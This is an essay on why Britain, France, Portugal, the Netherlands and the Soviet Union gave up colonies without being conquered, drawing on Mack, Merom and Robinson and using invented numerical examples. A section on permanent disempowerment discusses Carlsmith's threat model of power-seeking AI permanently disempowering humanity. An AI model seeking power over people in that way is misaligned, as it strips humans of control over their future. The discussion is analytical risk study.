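# Why twentieth-century empires gave up their colonies without being conquered, and whether rule by AI could end the same way

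## The withdrawals and the question they raise

Between 1945 and 1991 Britain, France, Portugal and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all the territories they ruled outside their heartlands. No colonial people had invaded them, and they usually still had the soldiers, weapons and money to keep fighting. *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, by the historians Jansen and Osterhammel, counts about 644 million people living in colonies, protectorates and other dependencies in 1938. Today about 2 million people live in the territories that the United Nations still lists as non-self-governing. The UN grew from 51 members in 1945 to 144 in 1975, and most of the new members were former colonies.

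Scholars have long disputed why the rulers let go. The political scientist Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) gives the best-known answer, that a long war divides the ruling country at home until its government can no longer carry on. Others reply that resistance had made the territories ungovernable, or that the empires only swapped direct rule for cheaper kinds of influence. Jansen and Osterhammel think it naive to ask why overseas empires ended at all, and would rather ask why the process began when it did and why rulers kept control of it in some places but lost control in others. Every case in which the army was still standing also raises the narrower question of what makes rulers stop when they are able to go on.

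### The basic terms, with Algeria as the example

France invaded Algeria in 1830 and left in 1962. France was the metropole, the home country of an empire, and Algeria was the colony. Jürgen Osterhammel defines colonialism, in a passage quoted by the University of Zurich, as rule over a majority by a minority of foreign invaders, who make the big decisions "in pursuit of interests that are often defined in a distant metropolis". Northern Algeria was legally made up of French departments, like Normandy, so ministers in Paris could deny that it was a colony. But the decisions still came from Paris, and the Muslim majority had little part in them.

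Roughly a million Europeans lived in Algeria as settlers, meaning people from the metropole, or their descendants, who lived permanently in the colony and would lose their position if it became independent. Their interests differed from those of the French at home, such as a shopkeeper in Lille, who could do without Algeria. Most of the settlers fled in 1962 (Frederick Cooper, *Decolonizing Decolonization*, 2025).

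Capability means the soldiers, weapons and money a power could use. Resolve is its willingness to keep bearing the losses and expense of holding a territory. One can rise while the other falls, as happened in Algeria. When the fighting began in 1954, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, ruled out any negotiation with the rebels. France then put as many as four hundred thousand men into the country, by Mack's figure. Seven and a half years later, President Charles de Gaulle granted Algeria independence with the support of most French voters, although France had a far bigger army there than when the war began.

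In a talk, the Harvard political scientist Kertzer (2019) treats capability and resolve as separate causes of how conflicts end. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of the talk, defines resolve as the ability to stand firm while others back down. It lists two kinds of loss that affect resolve, those from fighting and those from giving way, which include lost reputation. It also repeats Kertzer's warning that nobody can observe resolve directly, which is a problem for the history of empires. If the only evidence that a government's resolve failed is that it withdrew, then saying its resolve failed doesn't explain the withdrawal. The explanation needs evidence from before the decision, such as votes, cabinet minutes, desertions or opinion polls.

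Mack uses "political capability" to mean what older strategists called will, so anyone who takes the phrase to mean troops and guns will think Mack is arguing the opposite.

### The main withdrawals

| Date | Territory | Ruling power | Had its army lost in the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | India, including what became Pakistan | Britain | No; there was no war of independence |
| 1948 | Palestine | Britain | No; it left amid an insurgency and a civil war |
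| 1954 | Indochina | France | Yes, in one great battle, though most of the army was intact |
| Around 1960 | Most of British and French Africa | Britain, France | No; mostly negotiated handovers |
| 1962 | Algeria | France | No; the army had the upper hand |
| 1967 | Aden | Britain | No; it left amid an insurgency |
| 1974–75 | Angola, Mozambique, Guinea-Bissau and the island colonies | Portugal | No general defeat; hardest pressed in Guinea-Bissau |
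| 1989 | Afghanistan | Soviet Union | No; it held the main cities and left under an agreement |
| 1989 | Eastern Europe | Soviet Union | No; its troops did not fight |
| 1991 | The Soviet republics | Soviet Union | No; some shootings, no war |

A list of colonial withdrawals is a biased sample. Colonial armies often won, and some of their victories lasted for years. France crushed a major rising in Madagascar in 1947–49, an episode Jansen and Osterhammel describe as both gruesome and successful, and stayed until 1960. New Caledonia, French since 1853, is still French, although riots over its voting rolls killed at least fourteen people there in 2024. So a revolt does not predict a withdrawal, at least not soon afterward.

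Withdrawal could be violent even when the imperial army was undefeated. The partition of British India turned about 15 million people into refugees. The wars in Indochina and Algeria were among the most violent events of the second half of the century, and nobody has a precise count of the dead in either.

The Soviet entries differ in kind from the rest. Afghanistan and the states of Eastern Europe were formally sovereign, though Soviet troops helped keep their governments in power. The republics that left in 1991 were parts of the Soviet state itself.

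### Three things that go by the name of defeat

Much of the disagreement over whether these empires "lost" comes from using one word for losing a battle, being unable to win a war without casualties or spending that the ruler finds unacceptable, and having one's ability to fight destroyed.

In 1954 the Vietminh, the Vietnamese independence movement, destroyed a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Mack estimates that the battle involved only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina. That figure somewhat understates the blow, since the garrison included some of the best troops France had there, but France could still have raised and sent another army. By contrast, France won the Battle of Algiers in 1957, when General Jacques Massu's paratroopers broke the city network of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement. The FLN never regained the military initiative, but France still left Algeria.

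The standard text on wars that demand too great a sacrifice is *On War*, a nearly two-century-old work by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. He observed that states seldom fight until one side is helpless. They can also make peace because success is unlikely or would require too much sacrifice. The value of the political object limits what a state should sacrifice for it, and once the sacrifice exceeds that limit, "the object must be given up".

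Clausewitz gives no formula, but the reasoning fits in a line. Let V be what holding the territory is worth to the ruler, over and above whatever influence it could keep after leaving. Let B be the price of backing down, in reputation or in trouble with settlers and officers, C the cost of fighting on, and p the chance that fighting on will work. Leaving now costs B. Fighting on costs C for certain, brings V with probability p, and still ends in paying B if it fails. Fighting on is therefore worth it only while

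p × (V + B) > C.

Insurgents can raise C and lower p without winning a battle. V falls when people change their minds about empire, or when they discover that trade and military bases would survive independence. The rival explanations are hard to tell apart because they all end with the same inequality reversing and differ about which term changed. The formula also treats the ruler as a single decision-maker, which no government is. In Algeria the settlers had most of V and the families of French conscripts bore much of C, so a lot depended on whose interests counted in Paris.

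By "disarming the enemy", Clausewitz means destroying its ability to fight. The victor breaks the armed forces and then occupies the country, because a country left alone can raise new forces. Japan's empire ended this way in 1945. According to Jansen and Osterhammel, no liberation movement had been able to challenge Japanese rule in the colonies before then, and when American military power brought the empire down, Tokyo could not even decide whether to retreat.

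None of the cases in the table resembles Japan. The Soviet Union in 1991 is awkward to classify, because the state ceased to exist while its army was unbeaten. The line between being unwilling to bear a ruinous burden and being unable to fight on is also unclear. Clausewitz describes wearing an enemy out as gradually exhausting both its physical powers and its will, so a long enough war reduces capability as well as resolve. Anyone who credits the insurgents with a victory can fairly point to that.

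### Whether the Soviet collapse was a decolonization

Jansen and Osterhammel confine decolonization to empires that spanned continents and to roughly 1945–75, when the Soviet Union was still intact. They acknowledge a parallel with the Soviet breakup, since many people in the new states experienced independence as release from a Russian yoke. But the republics had no worldwide movement behind them and little lasting support from abroad, and racism played hardly any part. The Communist Party also bound the republics' elites together far more tightly than any overseas empire had managed, and local people already held much of the local power, which helped make the exit smooth. The two historians prefer to explain the breakup through the Cold War.

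Cooper, who studies French and British Africa, raises a similar doubt by considering the word "colonial". The tsars' empire mixed hundreds of peoples, both in its territory and in the upper ranks of its government. All of them, including Russians, were subjects without the rights of citizens. The empire moved groups around as it saw fit, so the people who colonized a region might be prisoners, religious dissenters or peasants invited from abroad.

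The Soviet Union that followed was on paper a federation of national republics, and communists of many nationalities held authority in it. It also made Russian the language people needed to advance. Under Stalin it displaced millions of people or sent them to camps, often selecting them by ethnicity, so Cooper does not dismiss the charge of colonial attitudes. When the union broke up, there was no mass exodus of Russians from the other fourteen republics like the flight from Algeria. Cooper prefers to call the events of 1989–91 "deimperialization", though he concedes that almost no one uses the term.

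Some scholars and activists reject this caution, including members of Russia's indigenous peoples who insist that various peoples inside the Russian Federation still have colonial status. They have a point about the violence and the hierarchy. But Cooper is more convincing on the structure of rule, because it is hard to say where the Soviet metropole ended and the empire began. That structure is what matters for explaining why a ruler withdrew. "Withdrawal" is the safer word for all ten rows of the table because it doesn't imply that Estonia was a colony in the way Kenya was.

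How final these endings are is also debatable. Jansen and Osterhammel think alien rule has lost its legitimacy, probably for good. Cooper writes of "reimperialization" and points to Russia, which seized two Georgian provinces in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and set out to conquer the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

### Permanent disempowerment

This history matters to writers on AI risk because one of their main arguments depends on people losing power permanently. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) sets out six premises that lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity. One premise is that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, leaving people with no real say over their future. Carlsmith gave this premise a 40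 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones hold. He put the chance of the whole argument holding by 2070 at about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in 2022. The argument requires permanence because people who lost control for sixty years and then regained it would have suffered a disaster but would still have most of their future ahead of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two conditions: people lose their influence over the decisions that matter, and they never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Colonized peoples met the first condition, many of them for generations, but turned out not to meet the second. Carlsmith's own comparison is with chimpanzees, who are powerless beside humans even though no single human or institution rules the world. Humans have never given up that power, so colonial rule is the more hopeful comparison. How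 far it applies to AI depends on why the colonial rulers left.

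## The view that the ruling power's resolve gives way

Before 1914 European armies put down most colonial resistance quickly and with few troops. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about fifteen thousand. After 1945 much larger and better-armed forces failed in some of the same places. Mack's 1975 article tries to explain this change. Part of the explanation is tactical. At Omdurman in 1898 Sudanese soldiers charged British machine guns across open ground. Later insurgents avoided such battles and hid among villagers, in cities or in the mountains, and the imperial army could not destroy them. Mack takes their survival as given and asks why it made the stronger side leave.

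### How a long war divides the metropole

None of the insurgent movements Mack considers could invade the ruling power's homeland, and the ruling power could replace any army it lost. Mack reasons that insurgents who succeeded must therefore have done so by destroying the government's political ability to send more troops. This doesn't quite follow, because pressure from another state can also make a ruling power give in. His own example is Indonesia, where the United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Netherlands unless the Dutch settled with the nationalists. He grants that such pressure often matters but offers no general account of it.

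The same imbalance means that the two sides are fighting different kinds of war. The insurgents have a foreign army in their country, so their war is total and comes before nearly everything else they want. The metropole's war is limited, because nobody in Paris or London expects to lose the homeland. It has to compete with housing, pensions and rival ministries for money and men. As soon as the bill grows, people start to argue about whether to fund hospitals instead, which nobody could seriously have proposed as an alternative to fighter planes in Britain in 1940.

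Moral judgments also depend on the stakes. Mack contrasts the bombing of Dresden, which he says caused no moral outrage in Britain, with the protests over napalm and defoliants in Vietnam. In fact, a bishop and a few members of Parliament objected to the bombing of German cities, but most people accepted it. Mack doubts that the British were more callous than Americans a generation later. The British thought their survival depended on winning. Soldiers, too, are more willing to fight when the stakes are high. American troops fought well in the Second World War, but in the last years of the Vietnam War there were mutinies, mass desertion and murders of officers who ordered dangerous patrols.

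Mack calls dead soldiers and burnt trucks direct costs. They matter strategically only if they lead to indirect costs, the political and psychological effects at home. Insurgents therefore gain when the ruling power sends more troops, because a bigger army usually means conscription, higher taxes and inflation. The government faces a dilemma that the guerrillas understand well. If it spreads its forces out to hold territory, each post is open to attack, and if it concentrates them, it leaves other districts unguarded. Sending more troops would ease this military problem but worsen the political one at home, and withdrawing some would do the opposite.

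Eventually the quarrel over the war takes up time and goodwill that the cabinet needs for its other plans, so even ministers who don't care about the colony have a reason to want the fighting to end. Mack finds early signs of this in the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22, both of which predate the great wave of decolonization. In both, long and bitter resistance produced opposition in Britain, which the quick colonial victories of the period had not.

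### What it means to have no choice

Mack argues that leaders make concessions when the balance between factions has moved against the war, whatever they privately believe: "They concede because they have no choice." He rejects two familiar accounts of these endings. One is that the whole country gradually tires of the war. War-weariness exists, but he does not think it spreads steadily and evenly. The other, which he finds even less convincing, is that leaders come to see the war as wrong.

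The army is still there, but the government can no longer put together the votes, money and recruits for another campaign without giving up things that it, or the people who keep it in office, value more. Later writers often shorten this to a loss of will. Deriglazova (2014), in *Great Powers, Small Wars*, describes the "dilution" of a great power's political will by economic, political and social processes at home. The phrase is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that one person loses heart. In Mack's account, resolve belongs to a coalition and can fail even when the president is as determined as before.

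A refused troop request or a broken coalition is better evidence of failing resolve than a remorseful memoir or a gloomy opinion poll. In early 1968 Communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive and suffered heavy losses. The American military then asked for another 200,000 men and, for the first time, the government refused, although the situation on the ground had worsened.

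### An illustration: when another year of war is worth it

The numbers here are invented and describe no actual colony. The earlier inequality weighed a whole war. To weigh a single year, let c be its cost and q the chance that it brings final victory, keep V as the value of the colony, and leave out the price of backing down for now. Fighting on then pays only while

q × V > c.

If the colony is worth V = 10 and fighting costs c = 1 a year, the yearly chance of victory, q, must exceed 10 percent for fighting to be worthwhile. Halving the yearly cost lowers that threshold to 5 percent. Victory takes 1/q years on average, so at 10 percent it takes an average of ten years, and the expected cost equals the colony's value.

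The sum does not include past losses. If q, V and c never changed, a government with good reason to fight in the first year would have equally good reason in the eighth, so the length of a war cannot by itself explain why it ends. In Mack's account, c changes, rising because the domestic quarrel adds to it. Escalation may not help. Doubling the army might raise q from 8 to 12 percent, but if it also doubles c, the government's average loss grows from 0.2 to 0.8 a year.

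The estimate of q should fall as well. Suppose a government initially thinks the war is equally likely to be hopeless or to be winnable with a one-in-five chance each year. Its starting q is 10 percent. Each year without victory is slight evidence that the war is hopeless, and after five such years q is down to 4.9 percent. At c = 1, the war was barely worth starting. At c = 0.5, the government would rationally fight for five years and then leave, even if it had lost no battles and no one had become more tired or more humane. This arithmetic underlies Henry Kissinger's remark, which Mack quotes, that the guerrilla wins if he does not lose.

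### Why settlers fight on

Settlers have more to lose from backing down than the government at home. Putting this loss, B, back into the condition gives q × (V + B) > c. For a government in London, B may be some embarrassment and a few resignations, but a white farmer in Rhodesia stood to lose political dominance and possibly the farm. If B is 90 while V and c stay at 10 and 1, fighting on makes sense at any chance of victory above 1 percent.

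Mack argues that settlers make withdrawal harder. They are fiercely loyal to the mother country until they think it is about to desert them, and then they may try to break away. Algeria's settlers tried and failed, but Rhodesia's white government declared independence in 1965, and Britain responded only with nonmilitary protests. After a successful break, the insurgents face a settler regime that is fighting for survival as they are, instead of a metropole whose voters could do without the territory. The conflict becomes in effect a civil war for supremacy. The regime may be far weaker than the empire was but still a more formidable enemy, because it faces almost no domestic restraint on using force. Mack put Rhodesia, South Africa and Israel in this class, and thought such regimes argue only about how to fight the insurgents.

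He was right that this makes for long wars, but the distinction was less firm than he claimed. White rule ended in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994, after negotiations and with both regimes' armies intact. Most white South Africans stayed. It seems that B can fall if settlers come to believe they can lose power and keep their homes.

### The limits Mack set, and a prediction that failed

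The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mack gives two reasons why political attrition never began. The resistance ended too fast for losses to build up, and the stakes were very high for Soviet leaders, who feared that a successful revolt would spread to the other satellites and then to the Soviet Union itself. He thinks it "virtually impossible" to build one model that covers every case, because interests, regimes and outside pressures differ so much, and he warns that anyone who tries will be tempted to bend the facts to fit. He calls his own work a framework for directing research.

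In his conclusion he goes further and writes that, over time, the burden of such wars will "inevitably" produce widespread opposition at home. He applied the idea to two conflicts then in progress, Portugal's African wars and the British campaign in Northern Ireland, and judged that in both countries the question was now when and how to withdraw. Portugal had left its African colonies by the end of 1975. Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom, although the Irish Republican Army met his condition by remaining undefeated for another two decades. Perhaps the conflict never burdened voters in England enough for them to quarrel over it, since Britain had ended conscription by then and fought with professional soldiers. Whatever the reason, insurgents can survive for a very long time without wearing down the ruling power's resolve, so the opposition he predicted is not inevitable.

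### Merom's account of democracies

The Northern Irish case raises the question of which ruling powers are vulnerable to losing their resolve. In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), the political scientist Gil Merom argues that democracies are vulnerable and other kinds of state mostly are not. By a small war he means one in which a far stronger state uses ground troops against guerrillas. His explanation has three parts. Instrumental dependence is how much the state relies on society for what it needs to fight, above all soldiers. The normative difference is the gap between what the state demands and what the liberal part of society will accept, both in lives lost and in brutality toward others. Political relevance is how much influence those dissenters have. When a state depends heavily on its citizens, and politically influential citizens reject the casualties or the methods, it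 cannot sustain a long war.

To win, a state needs its people to accept some mixture of casualties and cruelty, and the less they accept of one, the more they must accept of the other. A government can lose fewer soldiers by relying on bombing, artillery and harsh interrogation, but moral opposition grows as reports of what this does to civilians reach home. If it restrains the army, more soldiers die and their families object. Merom does not think either objection would be enough alone. Too few people protest purely on behalf of foreigners, and the state can quiet those who fear for their sons by shifting the danger onto the other side's civilians. When both groups are active, placating either one provokes the other.

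A government under this pressure may then start lying about the war or harassing its critics. This draws people into the opposition who had no strong view about the colony but object to censorship and police violence, and the war begins to look like a threat to democracy at home. Insurgents follow this domestic opposition closely. Merom cites Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese official, who recalled that the leadership listened to the radio every day for news of the American antiwar movement and took confidence from it.

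Vietnam is also Merom's best evidence that self-interest made the moral case against the war more effective. Early protest came mainly from black Americans, some clergy, and academics and students at elite universities. In November 1965 two men set themselves on fire, one of them outside the Pentagon, and policy did not change. Draft deferments were still protecting most college students. In 1969 a lottery replaced much of that system, students became more likely to be sent to war, and campus protest grew larger and angrier even though American deaths had fallen sharply since 1968. As President Nixon brought the ground troops home, protest subsided, and he was able to keep bombing until almost the end. If moral outrage had been driving events, the bombing should have been harder to continue than the ground war. The sequence suggests that self-interest mattered, but it comes from one country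 in a turbulent decade, and Merom acknowledges that the civil-rights struggle also shaped the protests.

Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 gives him some further support. At the peak, Israel had about 2 percent of its Jewish and Druze population in the field, many of them conscripts and reservists, and the educated classes were heavily represented in combat units. The American share in Vietnam was a small fraction of that. Sixteen weeks into the Lebanon war, after militiamen allied with Israel had massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, some 200,000 Israelis demonstrated, by Merom's cautious estimate. In proportion to population, that would have been 12 million people in the United States. The largest American demonstration against the Vietnam war drew at most 300,000 and came almost five years in. Israel pulled back most of the way within three years, though it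 kept a strip of southern Lebanon until 2000, whereas the United States fought in Vietnam for eight. Instrumental dependence predicts this pattern, but a simpler explanation also fits, which is that Israel is a small country where news and grief travel fast.

### Where Mack and Merom disagree

Both accounts put the decisive struggle inside the metropole, but they disagree about how much the form of government matters. Mack thinks it is secondary, because politics under any regime is a contest over resources, and a dictatorship that bans protest will still have the argument within its ruling elite. Merom thinks it is the main factor, and that undemocratic states fail in small wars mostly because they lack the strength to win. The Portuguese dictatorship and the Soviet Union are therefore much harder for Merom to explain than for Mack.

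Merom also objects to a view held by many theorists, and which makes up half of Mack's argument, that insurgents win because they have more at stake. Rebels in the ancient world risked extermination and usually lost, and the Kurds and Tibetans have suffered more than the Algerians did without winning independence. Weaker sides often had everything at stake before 1945 too, so this can't explain why they began winning afterwards. The objection doesn't affect the other half of Mack's argument, about what a limited war does to the metropole. The insurgents' greater stake explains at most why they hold out long enough for those effects to matter.

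Merom is less convincing on how well brutality works for states that can get away with it. The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *Merom review*, notes that in most of the book's examples of successful repression, which range from the Athenian destruction of Melos to Indonesia's rule over East Timor, popular resistance continued and did the conqueror real damage. East Timor became independent in 2002, the year before the book came out. Democracies also don't all hold back to the same degree. Scarinzi, who compares the British campaigns in Palestine, Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus, reports that recent historians have found more variation in indiscriminate violence than the conventional view allowed. Domestic opinion evidently left British commanders some room to use such violence.

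### When those who pay can vote

The invented metropole now has two groups of voters. A colonial lobby of settlers, investors and officers makes up a tenth of them. It gets 6 of the 10 units that the colony is worth but bears only a tenth of the yearly cost. Everyone else gets the other 4 units and bears the rest of the cost. Each group favors another year of war only if q times its share of the value exceeds its share of the cost.

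| Whose gains and losses count | Value of the colony to them | Yearly cost to them | They fight on while q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country's | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| The colonial lobby's | 6 | 0.1 | 1.7% |
| Everyone else's | 4 | 0.9 | 22.5% |

If only the lobby has a say, the war continues even at a 3 percent chance of victory, which is ruinous for the country as a whole. If the majority decides, the war stops whenever the chance of victory is below 22.5 percent. A change in who votes, or in whose votes a government needs, can therefore end a war even if nothing changes on the battlefield. The table leaves out moral revulsion, which counts as an extra burden on people who bear none of the war's casualties or taxes.

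Quiggin concludes that leaving is often not a failure. In a dictatorship or an oligarchy the people pay for a war while the rulers collect the loot and the glory, so such states persist in wars that a democracy would abandon. He suggests retitling Merom's book *How Democracies Get out of Bad Wars*. He also doubts that V was ever large. Norman Angell argued before the First World War that conquest doesn't enrich the citizens of a modern economy, who still have to pay wages and market prices in the conquered land, and Quiggin thinks events proved him right. His argument is a useful corrective to talk of failing resolve, which makes every withdrawal sound like weakness, but it goes a bit far. At a q of 15 percent, the country in the table would gain on average by fighting on, but its majority would still vote to leave. Voters aren't weighing the country's total gain or loss, so they can be wrong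 about it in either direction.

*The Myth of Military Myopia* (Caverley 2009) points to the opposite danger, that voters may be too willing to fight. Reluctance to lose lives and money may explain why democracies fight insurgents badly, using firepower instead of patient work among the population, but it doesn't explain why they start such wars. Caverley suggests that the average voter may not bear these losses. In 2005 the richest fifth of Americans paid 69 percent of federal taxes and the middle fifth paid 9 percent. If the state fights with expensive machines funded by wealthy taxpayers and spares most families the draft, a typical voter can sensibly support a war with poor odds of success. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the losses.

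The invented country shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose it replaces most of its infantry with aircraft, which doubles the yearly cost to 2 and lowers q from 15 to 8 percent. The country as a whole now loses heavily on the war, spending 2 a year for an expected gain of 0.8. But suppose also that taxes on the rich cover so much of the cost that the majority pays only 0.3 a year. The majority's expected gain is 8 percent of 4, or 0.32, which is slightly more than it pays, so the voters who would have ended the cheaper and more winnable war now support this one.

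In American polls from June 1965, about 80 percent of respondents doubted that air power alone could stop North Vietnamese infiltration of the South, or weren't sure, yet 58 percent wanted to keep bombing the North. Caverley interprets this as a realistic public preferring to spend money rather than soldiers' lives. However, the question presented the bombing as retaliation, so some of the 58 percent may have wanted to hit back. A 1967 poll reported in *Democratic Militarism* is stronger evidence for Caverley's interpretation. Only 44 percent of Americans said the war had affected their personal lives, and more of those people mentioned inflation than casualties.

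So voters restrain a war only when enough of them feel its effects, and governments have learned to shield them. After their failures in Algeria and Vietnam, France and the United States came to rely on professional troops. American liberals had expected that ending the draft would limit the state's power to make war. Merom thinks they badly miscalculated, because presidents could now send soldiers abroad without frightening the middle class. In 1990, as American forces gathered against Iraq, the former antiwar activist Daniel Ellsberg was among those calling for the draft's return.

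## The views that resistance made rule unworkable, or that control only changed its form

Mack and Merom both explain the end of a war by what happened inside the metropole. Thomas (2014), in *Europe, the War, and the Colonial World*, warns that explaining decolonization by a failing capacity or will to rule leaves out what colonized people did. Thomas adds that popular imperialism in France and Portugal was stronger after 1945 than before, which counts against the view that the public had simply lost interest in empire.

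Two rival accounts avoid this problem. According to the first, colonized people made the colonies too expensive to govern, and Europe lost its resolve as a result. According to the second, the rulers gave up much less control than the independence ceremonies suggested.

### Why colonial rule was cheap, and how it could stop being cheap

In 1940 Lord Lloyd, the British colonial secretary, put the population of the African territories under the Colonial Office at more than 43 million. Britain governed them with about 1,200 administrative officers, or one for every 36,000 people. The chiefs who collected the taxes were Africans, as were nearly all the clerks, interpreters and constables.

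The British historian Ronald Robinson built a theory on this fact in 1972. He held that local collaboration helped to create empires, preserve them and eventually dissolve them, as Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues explain in *Cooperation and Empire*. He wanted one theory to explain both how "a handful of European pro-consuls" had controlled such large societies and how fairly small nationalist elites later persuaded the pro-consuls to leave.

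Colonial rule involved two bargains. The colonial government gave a local chief or official a salary and protection against rivals, and in return he delivered taxes, labor and quiet. But he could deliver them only while his own people obeyed him, so he also had to bargain with them. If the government demanded too much, he lost his followers and was no longer useful to it. The government could replace him, but then it made an enemy of someone with influence. Robinson argues that nationalists won by drawing these intermediaries away one group after another, and that this largely set the date of independence.

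None of this required loyalty. Ghulam Husain Khan came from a family that had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, and in the 1770s he went to work for the British. He also described how corruption among East India Company officials was draining Bengal's wealth. People like him could leave for a better employer, such as a nationalist party about to inherit the state.

A colony can become unprofitable after only a small share of its local staff quit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a colony needs 10,000 staff and brings in 20,000 units of revenue a year. A local employee costs 1 unit and a European costs 8. With 200 Europeans and 9,800 local staff, the wage bill is 11,400, which leaves a profit of 8,600. If a fifth of the local staff quit and Europeans replace them, the bill rises to 25,120 and the colony runs at a loss. It breaks even when about one local employee in eight has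 been replaced. In practice it would start losing money sooner, because the newcomers wouldn't speak the language or know who owed what, so revenue would fall too. A minister who decides to leave after reading such accounts has lost resolve, but because of events in the colony.

Bührer and colleagues trace part of the breakdown to the late nineteenth century, when colonial states began replacing chiefs with bureaucracies and lost touch with their subjects. After 1945 Britain and France made their rule harder by promising development. Smith and Jeppesen argue in *Britain, France and the Decolonization of Africa* (2017) that the new programs gave local people more openings to make claims on the state and provoked challenges to its authority. In India, wartime demands had already broken Britain's working arrangement with the Congress party.

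Resistance here includes much more than guerrilla war. Cooper's *Africa since 1940* describes Africans who gained a place in colonial political structures and used it to escalate their demands. In French West Africa, railway workers struck for five months in 1947–48 for equal treatment with French staff. Africans in the French Union had recently become citizens, so the French government couldn't easily justify giving their families less, but paying them all at metropolitan rates would have been ruinous.

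*Population Increase, Extralegal Appropriation, and the End of Colonialism* puts a similar idea into an economic model. People in a colony divide their time between productive work and subversion, which includes illegally taking the profits of colonial companies. Population growth raises the potential return to subversion until the colony becomes a net burden on the metropole. The model explains rebellion and withdrawal together, but it explains their timing less well. Crowded Nigeria and sparsely populated Gabon became independent within two months of each other in 1960, which suggests that something other than local population determined the timing.

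### Who gains from saying that the will was lost

Politicians had good reason to present withdrawal as their own choice. In 1946 the French prime minister Léon Blum said that possession of a colony is justified on the day it ends, when its people can govern themselves. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister from 1957 to 1963, called decolonization the triumph of imperial policy. Bruno Cardoso Reis, in a chapter of Jerónimo and Pinto's *The Ends of European Colonial Empires* (2015), treats such stories as myths that made the loss easier to accept. The British version presented a series of crises as the last stage of a long constitutional plan.

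Armies used the same idea for a different purpose. Some French officers insisted after 1962 that they had won in Algeria and that the politicians had thrown the victory away. Blaming a lack of will in Paris meant nobody had to ask whether the army's methods could ever have produced a country France could govern.

Still, a convenient explanation can be true. Nationalist parties had their own reasons for describing independence as a victory won by struggle, since that account justified their hold on the new states.

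Robinson's theory has a more serious weakness. Like explanations based on resolve, it becomes circular if the only evidence that collaboration failed is that the empire ended. It needs evidence that people stopped cooperating before the ruler decided to go, such as resignations or uncollected taxes. Kenya is a hard case for the theory because Britain left in 1963 even though many Kikuyu had fought on the government's side during the Mau Mau rising of the 1950s, and the government had won. Britain still had collaborators, though it may have run out of ones who would accept permanent British rule.

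### Indonesia, 1945–49

The Dutch war in Indonesia is a better test because resistance and foreign pressure were both strong, and diplomatic records show the timing of each. Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta proclaimed a republic in August 1945, two days after Japan surrendered. The Dutch had lost the islands to Japan in 1942, and when they returned, the republic controlled much of Java and Sumatra.

The Dutch thought they couldn't afford to let Indonesia go. Pierre van der Eng's 1988 study, which the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre summarizes in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, cites a 1945 estimate that the colony had generated almost 14 percent of Dutch national income before the war. In April 1947, Prime Minister Louis Beel warned that leaving would bankrupt the Netherlands.

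The Dutch attacked twice and called both offensives police actions. In July 1947 they seized productive territory, partly to persuade Washington that Indonesia was stable enough for a loan. In December 1948 they took the Republic's capital, Yogyakarta, and captured Sukarno, Hatta and much of the cabinet. The second offensive was a military success, but most of the Republican soldiers had slipped into the countryside, where they attacked roads, plantations and small garrisons. On March 1, 1949 they got back into Yogyakarta and held much of it for about six hours.

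The political damage was worse. The Dutch had been setting up federal states under friendly Indonesian leaders to outweigh the Republic. When the second offensive began, the cabinets of the two most important states, East Indonesia and Pasundan, resigned in protest. The sultan of Yogyakarta refused to govern on behalf of the Dutch. This is very close to what Robinson's theory predicts, and it happened before the Dutch gave way. Tens of thousands of Indonesians stayed in the Dutch colonial army, but soldiers could not provide a government that the rest of the population would accept.

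The American threat to stop Marshall aid, the program for rebuilding Europe, is the popular explanation and the one Mack gave, but the dates don't fit it very well. Days before the second offensive, Lovett (1948) reported in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia* that American officials had reserved the right to review any aid for use in Indonesia, and the Dutch attacked anyway. Washington then suspended new aid to Indonesia, though not to the Netherlands. Van der Eng found the suspension mostly symbolic, because officials had already authorized 61 of the 64 million dollars and deliveries continued.

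On January 28, 1949, the UN Security Council passed a resolution calling for the release of the Republican leaders and a transfer of sovereignty. By late February the Dutch government was proposing a conference and planning to invite Sukarno. A telegram in the State Department's files (1949) describes resistance to this plan from members of the coalition cabinet, parliament and the press. The bluntest American threat came only afterward, on March 31, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that without a settlement there was "no chance whatever" of Congress paying for military supplies to the Netherlands. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949) also records his warning that the dispute gravely endangered Marshall aid.

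Stikker answered that the Dutch would restore the Republican leaders to Yogyakarta only on certain conditions. He said that admitting the Republic's troops would put its leaders under pressures that made a settlement impossible. Five weeks later the two sides reached an agreement under which the Republican government returned. The Dutch transferred sovereignty on December 27.

So the threat probably hastened the last concession, about restoring the Republic, more than the decision to negotiate. The threat also depended on the resistance, because if the December offensive had destroyed the Republic, Acheson would have had no government to insist on restoring. Washington feared that the Dutch had given Moscow "a powerful propaganda weapon", in the words of an assessment published by the Roosevelt Institute for American Studies as *Consequences of Dutch Police* (2024). The Republic looked like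 a safe alternative because it had crushed a communist revolt in September 1948.

The Dutch decision also mattered. The Netherlands depended on dollars from abroad and could not have kept up the war indefinitely against American opposition, but it might have tried for another year. Hans Hirschfeld, an influential official, helped to change minds by arguing that Dutch firms no longer needed Dutch rule, because a treaty could protect their property and their right to send profits home. In the settlement, Indonesia took on substantial colonial debts and recognized those rights. Profits kept flowing to the Netherlands until Indonesia seized the companies in 1957.

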